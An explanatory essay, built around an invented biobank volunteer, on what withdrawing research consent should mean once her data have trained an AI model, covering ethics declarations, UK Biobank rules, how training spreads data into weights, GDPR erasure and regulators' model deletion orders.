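# Withdrawing consent after data has been used to train an AI model

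## The right to withdraw and what training does to data

Consent forms for medical research usually promise that participants may withdraw at any time without giving a reason. That promise dates from a period when research meant doing something to a person's body, and withdrawal meant that the researchers stopped doing it. Much research now uses stored records instead, sometimes to train AI models, which are programs that learn patterns from examples rather than following rules a programmer wrote. Deleting a record after training does not change the trained model. People disagree about what, if anything, a person who withdraws at that point should get.

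In an invented case, Ruth, who is 61, volunteers at a research centre, where she gives a blood sample, has a brain scan and signs a form allowing future health research. The centre shares her scan and 40,000 others with a university team. The team uses them to train a model that estimates, from a scan, how likely someone is to develop Alzheimer's disease, and puts the model online for anyone to download. A hospital downloads it and trains it further on its own patients' data so that it works better with the hospital's scanners. Two years later Ruth withdraws her consent. The centre can delete her scan the same day, but that won't change the answers either model gives. Ruth is a contributor, meaning a person whose data someone used to train a model. She agreed to give her data, but developers collect the data of many other contributors without asking.

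### From ending an experiment to withdrawing data

The right to withdraw was originally much narrower than the promise on Ruth's form. *The Nuremberg Code*, a list of ten principles that came out of the trial of Nazi doctors, allowed subjects to end an experiment if they reached a physical or mental state in which continuing seemed impossible, so second thoughts alone were not enough. Melham, Briceno Moraia and colleagues (2014) stress how conditional this right was in *The evolution of withdrawal*.

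The condition no longer appeared in the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964), a set of recommendations for doctors doing clinical research. Subjects could now withdraw permission "at any time during the course of clinical research", but this applied only to research with no therapeutic aim, and the declaration included no promise about what would happen to patients who left. The current *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) drops the restriction to non-therapeutic research and adds "without reprisal". Melham and colleagues explain that the addition matters because researchers recruit many participants from among patients, and a patient who fears worse care afterwards is not free to leave.

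Around the turn of the century, the right to leave a study grew to cover the participant's samples and data as well. Melham and colleagues trace this change to two documents. In 2002 the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which represents biomedical scientists, recognised a right to refuse storage of one's samples and to have them destroyed. In 2003 UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted a declaration on human genetic data. Under its article on withdrawal, researchers must stop using the person's data and samples and deal with them as the person wishes. If they cannot find out what the person wants, or the wish is unfeasible or unsafe, they must either destroy the material or irretrievably break its link to the person.

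UNESCO's one exception, which bears directly on AI, is that the right lapses once data are "irretrievably unlinked to an identifiable person". The declaration defines this as the destruction of any link to identifying information. According to the preamble, the growing amount of personal data was already making truly irretrievable unlinking harder to achieve.

Melham and colleagues suggest that this was the "high watermark" of withdrawal. As evidence of a retreat, they cite CIOMS's *International Ethical Guidelines* (2009) for epidemiological studies. Under these guidelines, researchers must stop gathering new data about a participant if she asks, but they may refuse to remove her existing data or samples from a database, provided that an ethics committee approves and the consent document states the policy clearly. CIOMS reasoned that removal may be very difficult, or impossible after anonymisation,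 that it could undermine the validity of studies that use the database, and that it would typically seem out of proportion to the person's interest, because she "does not bear any burden at present".

That last reason holds for Ruth's body but is weaker for her privacy. Melham and colleagues themselves point out that the main risk in this kind of research has moved from physical injury to disclosure of sensitive information.

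CIOMS has since changed its position. According to its *Working groups* page, it set out in 2011 to merge the 2002 and 2009 guidelines, and approved the result in 2016. Under the merged text, *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans*, a person who withdraws from a databank is entitled to have their data destroyed or returned, and nobody may use the data afterwards. The paragraphs on withdrawal no longer let researchers refuse by giving notice in advance. CIOMS also reversed the conclusion it had drawn from anonymisation in 2009. Because large datasets are now so easy to cross-match, it considers complete anonymisation "increasingly illusory" and the ability to remove a person's data from a dataset therefore more important.

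For collections like the one that holds Ruth's scan, the 2024 Declaration of Helsinki defers to its companion, the WMA's *Declaration of Taipei on Ethical Considerations regarding Health Databases and Biobanks* (2016). The Taipei declaration lets people ask at any time for their identifiable data to be removed from the database, but limits this to "future use". People must also be told, before they consent, that they will lose the option of withdrawing if the custodians make the data non-identifiable. The retreat that Melham and colleagues predicted therefore happened only in part, since the other main international text of 2016, from CIOMS, tightened the duty to delete.

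The WMA is revising the *Declaration of Taipei*, so the current text may soon change. The WMA's page on the declaration gives April 2025 as the start of the revision and lists expert meetings from December 2025 to September 2026. *Advancing Equity and Ethical Governance in Health Data and Biobanks* (2026), a WMA notice about the June 2026 meeting in Vatican City, lists artificial intelligence among the developments that led to the revision.

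### What biobanks changed

Ruth's research centre is a biobank, a long-term collection of human samples and linked health data that its custodians make available to many research projects. Some biobanks follow hundreds of thousands of volunteers for decades, while others consist of little more than a laboratory freezer and a spreadsheet. In either case, nobody can list at the outset everything that researchers will do with the samples and data.

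This is the reason for broad consent, which covers a range of future research under stated rules instead of one named study. CIOMS accepts it in the 2016 guidelines but distinguishes it from blanket consent. The form should set out the purpose of the collection, how long storage lasts, who gets access, what uses the custodians foresee and whether any of them are commercial. Melham and colleagues write that a person consents to "a regime of governance". Ruth approved a set of people and procedures that would decide on uses such as an Alzheimer's model for her, but she never approved the model itself.

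The breadth of consent varies considerably between studies. For *Handling ethical, legal and social issues in birth cohort studies*, Ries, LeGrandeur and Caulfield (2010) interviewed investigators from six projects in Europe and North America that follow children from birth or before. None of the projects asked for one-time consent to unlimited use. Born in Bradford, an English study, came closest, with fairly broad consent to storing samples for "future use". A Canadian study limited itself to allergic disease and planned to ask families for consent again every year. Most of the investigators still expected to keep the samples indefinitely. The problem of withdrawal after use is older than AI, since researchers in these studies have already been using a child's data for years by the time she can decide whether to take part.

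Biobanks complicate the old idea of withdrawal, first because nothing is happening to the participant. When a volunteer leaves a drug trial, the injections stop, so withdrawal takes effect at once. Ruth can't feel whether researchers are using her file, so her withdrawal is an instruction to other people about what they may do out of her sight.

Data sharing also makes withdrawal difficult. Custodians send copies to outside teams, who clean them, merge them with other datasets and publish summaries. Melham and colleagues write that one participant's data then become hard to trace, and practically impossible to remove once they are part of a larger summary from which individual contributions can't be isolated. They conclude that withdrawal has to mean forbidding future use, since past uses "cannot be undone". Some biobanks, including UK Biobank, have responded with tiered withdrawal, which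 lets participants choose a level from no further contact to no further use.

### How training turns records into weights

A trained model resembles one of those summaries in some ways, but following Ruth's scan through the process shows where the two differ.

A scan is already a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each tiny block of tissue. The university team pairs every scan with a label: 1 if the person went on to develop Alzheimer's disease, 0 if not. The model itself is a very long formula that takes in the grid and gives out a number between 0 and 1, the estimated risk. On the way it multiplies and adds thousands or millions of times, using a stock of adjustable numbers known as weights, or parameters. Before training the weights are random and the estimates worthless. Training improves them by repeating the same few steps:

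1. The training program picks a small batch of scans, say 32, and computes the model's estimate for each.
2. It compares the estimates with the labels and works out an error score, the loss, which is high when, for instance, the model gave a low risk to someone who fell ill.
3. For each weight, it calculates how the loss on each scan would change if that weight rose slightly. This quantity is the gradient.
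4. It shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the average loss, then moves on to the next batch.

For a single weight *w*, the last step is

new *w* = old *w* − *η* × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*₃₂) / 32

where *g*₁ is the gradient from the first scan in the batch, and so on, and *η* is a small number, chosen by the team, that controls how far the weight moves.

With 40,001 scans in batches of 32, one pass through the collection takes about 1,250 rounds. If the team makes fifty passes, each weight changes roughly 62,500 times. Ruth's scan enters the calculation in fifty of those rounds, each time as one of 32 terms in the average. After the last round, the team saves the weights in a file. The file contains no scans and the model runs without them, so deleting Ruth's scan from the archive does not change the model.

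The team also cannot look up Ruth's weights and reset them, because no weight depends on her scan alone. Every contributor's scan, including hers, produces a gradient for practically every weight in the model. Each weight's final value is its random starting number plus tens of thousands of small shifts, to which all the contributors' scans have added something.

Mixing Ruth's data with other people's would not by itself make her contribution impossible to remove. Suppose the centre had published the average age of its 40,001 volunteers. A clerk who knew that Ruth was 61 could multiply the average by 40,001, subtract 61 and divide by 40,000 to get the exact average without her. This kind of subtraction doesn't work for training, because the gradient from each scan depends on the weights at the moment the program computes it. Once Ruth's scan has changed the weights, even very slightly, every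 later batch starts from different weights, and other people's scans change them by different amounts than they otherwise would have. Even if the team had logged her fifty contributions, which few teams would do, and subtracted them all, the changes she had caused in everyone else's contributions would remain.

Her influence is the difference between the model the team has and the model it would have had without her scan. For one person among 40,001, that difference is probably minute, but it is spread across all the model's weights. Training can also store an item in the weights so fully that someone could reproduce it exactly or nearly so, which researchers call memorisation.

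The hospital's engineers trained their version by running the same steps on their own patients' scans, but they started from the downloaded weights instead of random ones, so Ruth's scan influenced it from the start. The hospital has never held her scan and does not know her name, so it has no record of hers to delete.

A published table of results does not change, but the model produces a new estimate for every patient who is scanned, based partly on what it learned from Ruth's data. The Taipei text's rule on withdrawal depends on the phrase "future use", but the text does not specify whether an estimate made next week would count as a future use of her data.

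### Six things a withdrawal could mean

When Ruth writes "I withdraw", she could be asking for any of the following, and different people would have to act on each.

1. **No further contact or collection.** The biobank stops writing to her and stops adding new information from her medical records. It can do this alone.
2. **Deletion of the record and prospective exclusion.** The biobank destroys her scan and asks the teams that hold copies to do the same. Prospective exclusion means that developers leave her out of future training while keeping the models they have. Somebody must still keep a note of who has withdrawn: LifeGene, a Swedish biobank that Melham and colleagues describe, retains a minimal record partly so that staff do not contact the person again.
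3. **Output suppression.** The developer stops the model, or the software around it, from revealing something about her. This matters most for models that generate text or images. An Alzheimer's model that returns one number per scan has less to give away, though not necessarily nothing. Her influence on the weights stays.
4. **Removal of her influence from the current weights.** The sure way is to train again from the beginning on the other 40,000 scans. Machine unlearning is the name for methods that try to reach the same result, or something near it, by changing the model that already exists.
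5. **Deletion of the model.** The university destroys the weights. Her influence on that copy goes, and so does everybody else's, along with whatever use the model was to patients.
6. **Recall of copies and downstream models.** A downstream model is one that somebody made from another by copying it, training it further or training on its outputs. The hospital's version is one. To recall them all, the university would need to know who had downloaded the model and have some power to make them comply, and a team that posts a file online may have neither.

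Doing one of these does not necessarily accomplish the others. The university could delete its model while the hospital kept using its own. A developer could suppress an output and keep the record behind it. The order matters too, because some unlearning methods need the record that the person wants deleted. If a biobank deletes it promptly, those methods may become unusable.

The international texts cover little of this list. The 2009 CIOMS guidelines guaranteed an end to new collection but left deletion of the record to the researchers' stated policy. The 2016 CIOMS guidelines and the WMA's Declaration of Taipei both provide for removing identifiable data from a collection and stopping its future use. Neither of the WMA's two declarations mentions trained models. UNESCO's phrase about following the person's wishes might cover the most, since Ruth could wish for any of the six items. But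 a university lawyer could argue that a file of weights falls under the exception for unlinked data, because it contains no name and no code leading back to one. Ruth's lawyer could answer that the exception was for data whose source nobody can identify, and that whether anyone can trace the weights back to Ruth is a question of fact about the particular model.

Four views of what withdrawal should achieve recur in the debate. The future-use view is that withdrawal should stop new uses of the data but leave completed work, including trained models, in place. The removal view is that withdrawal must also extend to models already trained on the data. The protection view is that withdrawal must end whatever can still expose or harm the person, and need not do more. The fair-terms view is that developers may limit withdrawal, or ask contributors to waive it, if the developers disclosed the limits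 fairly at the start and the contributors accepted them.

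## The view that withdrawal stops future use only

Biobanks already follow something close to the future-use view. If Ruth's centre did the same, its staff would destroy her scan, tell the university team to stop using their copy, and leave both Alzheimer's models as they are. Melham and colleagues defended this approach in detail in 2014, but they discussed samples and datasets, not trained models.

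### Why completed work might stay

Supporters of this view argue mainly on practical grounds that nobody can undo past uses of data. They apply the same argument to projects already under way, so a biobank participant may withdraw at any time, but the withdrawal affects only research that has not yet begun. In return, they expect the biobank to explain these limits before the participant joins, as part of informed consent.

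They also argue that completed research needs at least an archival record so that others can audit it, and they cite US government guidance on keeping data after a participant withdraws. Suppose 200 of the 40,001 volunteers withdrew and the centre erased all their data. A second team that reran the original analysis would get slightly different numbers and couldn't tell whether the withdrawals or a mistake had caused the difference. Erasure could do more harm in a drug trial, where some people drop out because of side effects and erasing their data would make the drug look safer than it is.

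Another argument for this view draws on Melham and colleagues' idea that a participant consents to a system of governance, which then decides on her behalf how to use her data. They don't spell out what this implies for past decisions, but it seems clear that those decisions stand. When the centre approved the Alzheimer's project, it used authority that Ruth had given it and had not yet taken back. Similarly, cancelling a power of attorney prevents the attorney from selling anything else but doesn't undo the sale of a house last year.

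Other people also have a stake in the result. Melham and colleagues want the relationship between participant and biobank to be "one of partnership not power", and they cite a public deliberation whose members wanted to balance individual autonomy against the public good of research. The other 40,000 volunteers gave their scans so that something useful would come of them, and nobody could rely on the result if any one volunteer could undo it.

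### When future use begins

Biobanks disagree about where past use ends and future use begins. Melham and colleagues quote several biobanks' rules from 2014. HUNT, a Norwegian biobank, deleted the data and destroyed the samples of anyone who withdrew, but "ongoing projects keep the de-identified data and material". HUNT said its partners needed to know they could finish their projects. CARTaGENE, in Canada, stopped giving researchers access to the person's data through the biobank, but left the data in current and completed studies.

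Our Future Health, a British programme, has a similar rule today. According to its *How can I leave the programme?*, staff destroy the data and samples of anyone who withdraws fully, except what they must keep for auditing, archiving and troubleshooting. They cannot remove the data from research that has already started or from datasets they prepared for release before the person left. The next release leaves out everyone who has fully withdrawn since the last one, according to the programme's *Participant data*.

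The argument from impossibility does not fully justify rules that exempt ongoing projects. Under HUNT's 2014 rule, a team whose project was approved in January could start training a model on Ruth's scan in June, months after she had withdrawn, even though it could easily leave her out. The exemption may still be worth having, because without it research partners' datasets would shrink halfway through a study, but this is a reason of convenience, and Ruth might reasonably give it less weight.

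### What UK Biobank asks of researchers

UK Biobank, which holds health data on about 500,000 volunteers, has published more detailed rules. In UK Biobank's *Access Procedures* (2022), the organisation calls participants' consent the "cornerstone" of its activities, although consent is not its main legal basis for handling the data. UK Biobank offers people who want to leave three options:

- **No further contact.** UK Biobank stops contacting the participant but keeps using her samples and information, and goes on collecting new information from her health records.
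- **No further access.** It also stops collecting new information. Researchers can still use what it already has.
- **No further use.** It destroys the information and samples she provided, so that researchers can no longer obtain them.

Only the last option affects training. In its 2007 ethics framework, which Melham and colleagues summarise, UK Biobank warned that under this option staff might not be able to trace every leftover sample they had sent out, would keep some information for audit, and could not remove information from analyses already done. The current summary for participants does not repeat these warnings, but it refers readers to the original consent form and leaflet for more detail.

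Researchers using UK Biobank data learn of withdrawals by email and are asked to remove the person's records "from further analyses" (*Manage your project*). UK Biobank is stricter than HUNT was, because a team in the middle of a project must leave the person out of its next analysis.

James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, received one of these emails after he had used UK Biobank data to train a model. *A.I.'s un-learning problem* (Pastis, 2023) quotes the email as reminding researchers that participants may ask "that their data no longer be used". It also told them that some participants in the project had done so. The quoted wording could cover the trained model or only future use of the records. Zou took the request to cover the model, realised that he could hardly carry it out, and went on to study how to delete data from trained models. On the future-use view,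 he could have complied simply by deleting the records and leaving them out of his next analysis.

UK Biobank's *Material Transfer Agreement* (2022), the contract that researchers sign, does not settle whether withdrawal stops future use only. Clause 4.4 requires researchers to deal "promptly and appropriately" with any no-further-use withdrawal. If they fail to, UK Biobank may end the agreement at once and require them to return or destroy the materials it provided. The clause on this penalty does not mention anything that researchers have made from those materials, such as a model.

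### The 90-day process

For years researchers downloaded UK Biobank data to their own computers. Since 2024 nearly all of them have had to work on a cloud platform run by the company DNAnexus. This gives UK Biobank more control over what happens after a withdrawal, because the files researchers use are on a system it can change.

According to DNAnexus' *Updating Projects for Participant Withdrawal*, the platform notifies the project's administrators, who have 90 days to act. When an administrator starts the update, the platform removes the files and databases it supplied that contain the withdrawn person's data and replaces them with updated versions. Any job using the old files at that moment fails. If nobody acts within 90 days, the platform removes the old files anyway.

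Researchers could run the update voluntarily from October 2025, and UK Biobank set 1 April 2026 as the date DNAnexus would start enforcing it, according to UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP*. Later that April, UK Biobank suspended the whole platform after sellers in China had offered participants' data online, according to its *Oversight Committee Report* (2026). Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports that the platform had passed an independent security check by late October but still needed official approval to reopen. The University of Manchester's notice for a December users' meeting, *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), refers to a staged reopening.

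DNAnexus confirms that during the grace period, researchers can still open files containing the withdrawn person's data until the update runs. That can be long enough to train an AI model, which often takes days rather than months. If Ruth's centre used the same system, a team could receive notice of her withdrawal, train a new model on her scan in the tenth week, accept the updated files in the twelfth and keep the model. The instruction about further analyses would presumably forbid this, but the platform would not prevent it.

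### Files that the platform does not update

The automatic update covers only the files the platform supplied. Researchers usually make many more of their own, for instance by extracting the columns they need, correcting errors and saving the result as a new table. DNAnexus tells researchers in *Key concepts* that a withdrawal will not change files they have downloaded or manipulated. Researchers are responsible for removing the person's records from those files before any further analysis.

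Some researchers were unsure what this required. In *Handling of participant withdrawals in the future*, a thread on UK Biobank's community forum, one asked whether to filter saved files with a program after each withdrawal or rebuild every file from scratch, which would take a lot of computing time. David Hinds, another user of the data, pointed out that the contract left investigators to decide what "promptly and appropriately" meant. A data analyst replied that the 90-day limit also applies to files researchers have made. Hinds answered that this requirement would force some teams to change how they work and probably belonged in the contract. A member of UK Biobank's community team passed the suggestion to the lawyers.

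Hinds also listed the dates of the most recent withdrawal notices his team had received: 3 May 2023, 5 September 2023, 17 December 2024 and 18 August 2025. The longest gap is more than fifteen months, so data from a participant who withdrew in mid-September 2023 could have stayed in the team's own files until the end of 2024. No one would have broken a rule, because the team would not have known about the withdrawal.

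Older downloads are harder to control. UK Biobank's *Guidance on Data Downloads and Exemptions* allows researchers who downloaded data before the switch to the platform to keep using them in approved projects. The Oversight Committee has recommended removing such copies "as far as possible". When the platform reopens, only researchers who have met their obligations will get access. In *UKB-RAP*, Collins (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive, lists deleting the data from finished projects among those obligations. The announcement does not mention models.

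Researchers also make weight files themselves, but the advice on filtering doesn't apply to these files because they contain no row for Ruth that a researcher could delete.

### Weights as "derived variables"

Under UK Biobank's policy *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, a team that trains a model on participants' data owns the model's architecture (the design of its calculations) and its weights. The team may keep the architecture to itself, but it must return the weights to UK Biobank as "derived variables". UK Biobank can then make them available to other researchers "in the normal way".

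A derived variable is usually a value that researchers calculate for each participant, such as the volume of one part of the brain, measured from a scan. Other researchers can then use the value without repeating the work. If a participant withdraws, UK Biobank can delete her value along with the rest of her record. It can't delete her contribution to weights that were trained on 40,001 people's scans. Its permission to share those weights doesn't expire either, because UK Biobank receives a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to the results that researchers produce.

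The rules for closing a project also treat data and models differently. UK Biobank requires researchers to confirm that they have destroyed the data or made them inaccessible, and that they have returned all their results. Weights count as results, so every project's model remains after the team loses access to the data, whether or not anyone has withdrawn.

The team may also give the trained model to outsiders. The main condition is that the team must first check whether anyone could use the model to retrieve individual participants' data, generate equivalent data or do research as if they had the data. If so, UK Biobank treats sharing the model as equivalent to giving direct access to participants' data, and forbids it. The policy also bars researchers from entering participants' data into publicly available generative AI models, which produce text, images or other data resembling what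 they were trained on.

The AI policy does not address withdrawal, and UK Biobank's instructions on withdrawal cover records, files and databases but not models. UK Biobank appears to have no rule on what should happen to a trained model when a participant withdraws, so in practice the model stays, since nobody has a duty to change it.

This arrangement is hard to reconcile even with the future-use view. Suppose Ruth withdraws in March, and in September a new team applies for the weights of the Alzheimer's model to start a project on Parkinson's disease. The project began after she withdrew, but whether a ban on future use covers it depends on whether the weights are a finding, which anyone may go on using, or a form of the data. UK Biobank's terms don't help much, because they place weights among researchers' results but give them the same name as values calculated from a participant's record.

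### Prospective exclusion in industry

Some privacy specialists at companies that train AI models on customers' data take a similar view. In *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, Kota, a senior product manager at Microsoft, describes how privacy teams respond when someone asks them to erase personal data. They delete the source data wherever it is stored and exclude the person's data from all future training, but they don't retrain models that have already learned from the data. Kota defends this as "the most honest answer" available.

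One argument for this view is that a company can guarantee today that it will exclude a person's data from future use, and an auditor can check that it does, whereas Kota judges that machine unlearning is not yet reliable or verifiable enough for a company to base its compliance on it. The other is that retraining would probably do little for the person's privacy, because her influence is spread so thinly across billions of weights.

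Kota attaches three conditions to this second point: the original training was lawful, the request comes from a single person, and tests have shown that the model is not memorising or leaking data. If any condition fails, Kota would consider retraining at the next planned update. In this qualified version of the future-use view, the old model may stay because it is probably harmless, and a company that has not tested its model can't use the argument. Kota also acknowledges that no regulator has yet tested the position in an enforcement case.

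The condition about a single person is harder to apply than it looks, because people rarely withdraw all at once. If 4,000 of the 40,001 volunteers left over ten years, each request would concern a negligible share of the data, and the centre could refuse to retrain the model every time. By the end, a tenth of the people whose scans had shaped the model would have withdrawn. A developer who relies on this argument would need to count withdrawals and decide in advance how many should trigger retraining.

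The effect of prospective exclusion also depends on how the developer builds the next version. If the university team trains a new model from random weights every two years and leaves out Ruth's data, her influence disappears from its current model within two years of her withdrawal. If the team saves money by starting from the old weights, her influence carries over to the new model, as it did at the hospital, and could carry over to every later version. In either case, the team could truthfully tell Ruth that it had excluded her data from future training.

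### Is a trained model finished work?

Melham and colleagues based their case on research that ends. An average is finished once it is published, but the Alzheimer's model is still in daily use. Several of the reasons for leaving completed work alone are weaker for a model that is still in use.

Nobody can unpublish a journal article that thousands of people have read, but the university can stop running its model tomorrow or train a replacement without Ruth's data. That may be too expensive to be worth doing for one person, but it is still possible, and the expense varies from model to model. The need for an audit record doesn't justify keeping the model in service either, because an auditor can work from a copy of the weights in a locked archive while the hospital does without the model. The argument from authority is stronger, because it depends on whether Ruth had agreed when the team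 trained the model, not on what the team can undo now.

medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) draws a sharp line between findings and models. medConfidential, which campaigns on the confidentiality of NHS records, wants researchers to test their models inside the secure computer systems that hold patients' data and to publish only what they learn. What should leave is "the new knowledge, not the large model itself". Its example of a proper finding is that the drug dexamethasone gives certain groups of patients better outcomes. Other doctors can assess such a statement and challenge it, whereas a file of many gigabytes "may include patient data" that nobody can see. The group is writing about what researchers may take out of a secure system, not about withdrawal, but its distinction would support treating findings as finished and models as unfinished.

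Defenders of the future-use view can fairly reply that medicine has long reused formulas derived from volunteers' data. A doctor can estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack by multiplying age, blood pressure, cholesterol and a few other measurements by fixed numbers and adding up the results. Researchers obtained those numbers by fitting the formula to the records of thousands of people, and leaving out one person would have changed them very slightly. Doctors apply such a score to new patients for years, and researchers adjust it for other countries, much as the hospital adjusted the Alzheimer's model. Hardly anyone would expect researchers to recalculate the score whenever a volunteer left the original study. If daily reuse of the score doesn't oblige them to recalculate it, reuse alone can't oblige the university to retrain its model.

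The reply shows that reuse alone can't be the objection, but not that models and risk scores deserve the same treatment. A computer can recalculate a ten-number score in seconds, so the effort involved can't be why people are content to leave the score unchanged. A more likely reason is that ten numbers fitted to thousands of people reveal almost nothing about any one of them. A model with millions of weights has far more room to store details of individual scans. People who accept risk scores because they are harmless can accept a model for the same reason only if it is harmless too, and the fact that it is complete doesn't show that it is.

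Custodians of health data already disagree about how to handle that uncertainty. UK Biobank lets researchers take a model out if they judge that it could not reveal participants' data. UK LLC, which gives researchers access to data from long-term population studies in a secure system, lets no AI model of any type or purpose leave, because participants' data might be embedded in the weights. Under that rule, the hospital could not have used the Alzheimer's model and patients would have lost any benefit it offered, but the custodian would know where every copy was if Ruth withdrew.

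## The view that withdrawal must reach the trained model

Supporters of the removal view start from the fact that the hospital still runs the Alzheimer's model every day. If Ruth's scan helped to produce this morning's estimates, then somebody was still using it this morning, after she had told everyone to stop. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Ruth's consent worked like a licence. It allowed other people to do things with her scan that they would otherwise have had no right to do.
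2. Running a model trained on her scan is a continuing use of the scan.
3. Withdrawal ends the licence from that day on.
4. The people who run the model must therefore change it so that it no longer depends on her scan, or stop running it.

People who hold the future-use view can accept the first and third steps, since they also think withdrawal stops new uses, but they reject the second. If they are wrong about the second step, their own rule requires removal, because every estimate the hospital makes after Ruth withdraws is a future use.

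### Does running the model use Ruth's scan?

Everyday comparisons support both sides. A travel company that licenses a photograph for its website must take it down when the licence ends, even though thousands of visitors have already seen it. A student who returns a library book may go on using what she learned from it. The hospital's position partly resembles each, because none of its files contains Ruth's scan, but every estimate uses weights that the scan helped to set.

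In *Forget Me Not?* (2026), an article on privacy law and machine unlearning, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad treat the model more like the photograph. They write that once someone withdraws consent, her data "should no longer affect the model's operations". The model's owner can achieve this only by removing her data's influence or switching the model off.

This reading covers too much. If any effect counts as a use, Ruth could demand a correction to the published average age of the centre's volunteers, and people who had left old heart studies could demand new risk scores. Supporters can answer that the university still controls its model and could replace it. But the centre could just as easily correct an average on its website, so the university's ability to replace the model doesn't show that it is using Ruth's data.

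A narrower version of this view is easier to defend. Running the model is much like leaving the photograph on the website if the weights retain something about Ruth in particular, but closer to the case of the student's knowledge if they retain only what 40,001 scans have in common. The second step would then be true of only some models.

Some supporters would resist narrowing it, because people don't withdraw only to protect their privacy. Hutson and colleagues base deletion rights on autonomy and control as well as on protection from harm. Suppose Ruth learns that an insurer has downloaded the model and uses it to set premiums. She might want no part in that, even if nobody could learn anything about her from the weights. Removal would end her scan's contribution, as she asked, but it would do very little for the insurer's customers, since a model trained on the other 40,000 scans would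 give them almost the same estimates.

### Withdrawal and erasure under the GDPR

If Ruth's centre were in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would govern what it did with her scan. The regulation applies to the "processing" of personal data, which covers almost anything an organisation does with information about an identifiable person. Under Article 7(3), people may withdraw their consent at any time. Earlier processing remains lawful, but the organisation can no longer rely on that consent for later processing. The university therefore did nothing wrong by training the model, and Ruth has no complaint about last year's estimates. She has a complaint about next week's estimates only if running the model processes her personal data, which is the legal version of the contested second step.

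Article 17 adds a right to erasure. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, explained how this right applies to research in its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes*, released for consultation in April 2026. Under the draft, an organisation must erase a person's data after she withdraws consent unless another legal basis justifies keeping them.

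That condition matters because many research bodies don't use consent as their legal basis. They may rely instead on a task in the public interest, and ask for consent because research ethics requires it. Ruth could then sign a consent form and later withdraw, but Article 7(3) would never have applied to her. She could still object to the processing, but the EDPB notes that an organisation may reject an objection if it needs the data for a public-interest task.

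There is also an exception for research, but only if erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it, and the organisation has put suitable safeguards in place. Losing one scan out of 40,001 would hardly impair the research, so the university would struggle to justify keeping Ruth's record on this ground. It would have a better case for keeping the model if her data could be erased only by destroying the model. The hospital probably could not rely on the exception, because it uses its version of the model to treat patients.

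The draft's rules on erasure concern data in general, but the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 (2024) deals with AI models directly, including those trained unlawfully. If such a model retains information about identifiable people, the EDPB treats running it as further processing of their data. The GDPR does not apply to the model's operation if the developer can demonstrate that it involves no personal data, but simply calling the model anonymous is not enough.

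This supports the removal view for fewer models than Hutson and colleagues have in mind. They ask whether Ruth's data affected the model, which her scan certainly did, while the EDPB asks whether the model still holds information about her. A model that returns a single number per scan may not. The EDPB also leaves regulators to decide case by case whether training a model and running it are separate activities. If they are, the university might try to justify running the model on a ground other than Ruth's consent, such as its legitimate interests, which a regulator would weigh against hers.

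Hutson and colleagues report that even where the law requires erasing a person's data from a model, regulators have given no definitive guidance on how thorough the erasure must be. The researchers think a regulator might accept a reasonable effort with the best available methods, but would probably not accept a model that could still produce the person's home address.

### Orders to destroy models

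The best precedent for the removal view is the model deletion order, also called algorithmic disgorgement, which requires a company to destroy models it built with wrongly obtained data. Regulators have issued these orders after deciding that deleting the data was not enough.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, issued one of the best-known orders against Everalbum, which developed the photo storage app Ever. According to the FTC's January 2021 announcement, Everalbum told users that it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they switched the feature on. It was already on for most users, and they couldn't switch it off until April 2019. The company also extracted millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with public datasets to develop facial recognition technology, some of which it sold to businesses. It had promised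 to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but the FTC alleged that it kept them all until at least October 2019.

The settlement, which the FTC made final in May 2021, required Everalbum to delete those people's photos and any facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos or videos. Everalbum also had to delete the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without users' express consent. The law firm Mintz (2024) quotes the order as covering models developed "in whole or in part" with the data, so a model had to be deleted even if most of its training images came from elsewhere. Everalbum had ninety days to comply. In January 2022, under its new name, Paravision, it reported that it had complied.

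Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called this an "important course correction", according to Harvard's JOLT Digest. He had objected to an earlier settlement over children's data on YouTube because it let Google keep its algorithms. In his view, a company that gives up the data but keeps what it learned from them still profits from breaking the law.

In March 2022 the FTC announced a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. Their weight-loss app for children as young as eight recorded users' names, birth dates, food intake, activity and weight. US law requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting such data from a child under 13. The FTC alleged that the sign-up process encouraged younger children to lie about their age, and that hundreds kept their access after correcting their birth dates. The companies had to destroy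 the unlawfully collected data and any algorithms derived from it, and pay $1.5 million.

More recently, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission announced in January 2025 that it had ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model for scoring customers (PIPC, 2025). The score estimated whether a person had enough money to cover purchases in Apple's App Store. To help build the model, the Korean payment service Kakao Pay had sent Alipay data on about 16 million users three times in 2018, including account balances and recent payments. It then sent user data every day for almost five years, covering about 40 million people in all. Kakao Pay had not obtained proper consent, and many of these people didn't use Apple devices. The PIPC fined Kakao Pay and Apple, and ordered Alipay to destroy the model to address the "root cause" of the violations.

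*Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reports that Kakao Pay sued over the sanctions against it, and that a Seoul court upheld them in June 2026. The court found that users had agreed to identification and billing, but not to a credit-style score. The case did not concern the order against Alipay.

In the United States, model deletion may be falling out of favour as a remedy. In March 2026 the FTC settled with the dating service OkCupid, which had given an outside company nearly three million users' photos in breach of its own privacy policy. The settlement bars OkCupid and its affiliate Match from misrepresenting their privacy practices, but the FTC's announcement does not mention deleting models. The same day, FTC commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could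 be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

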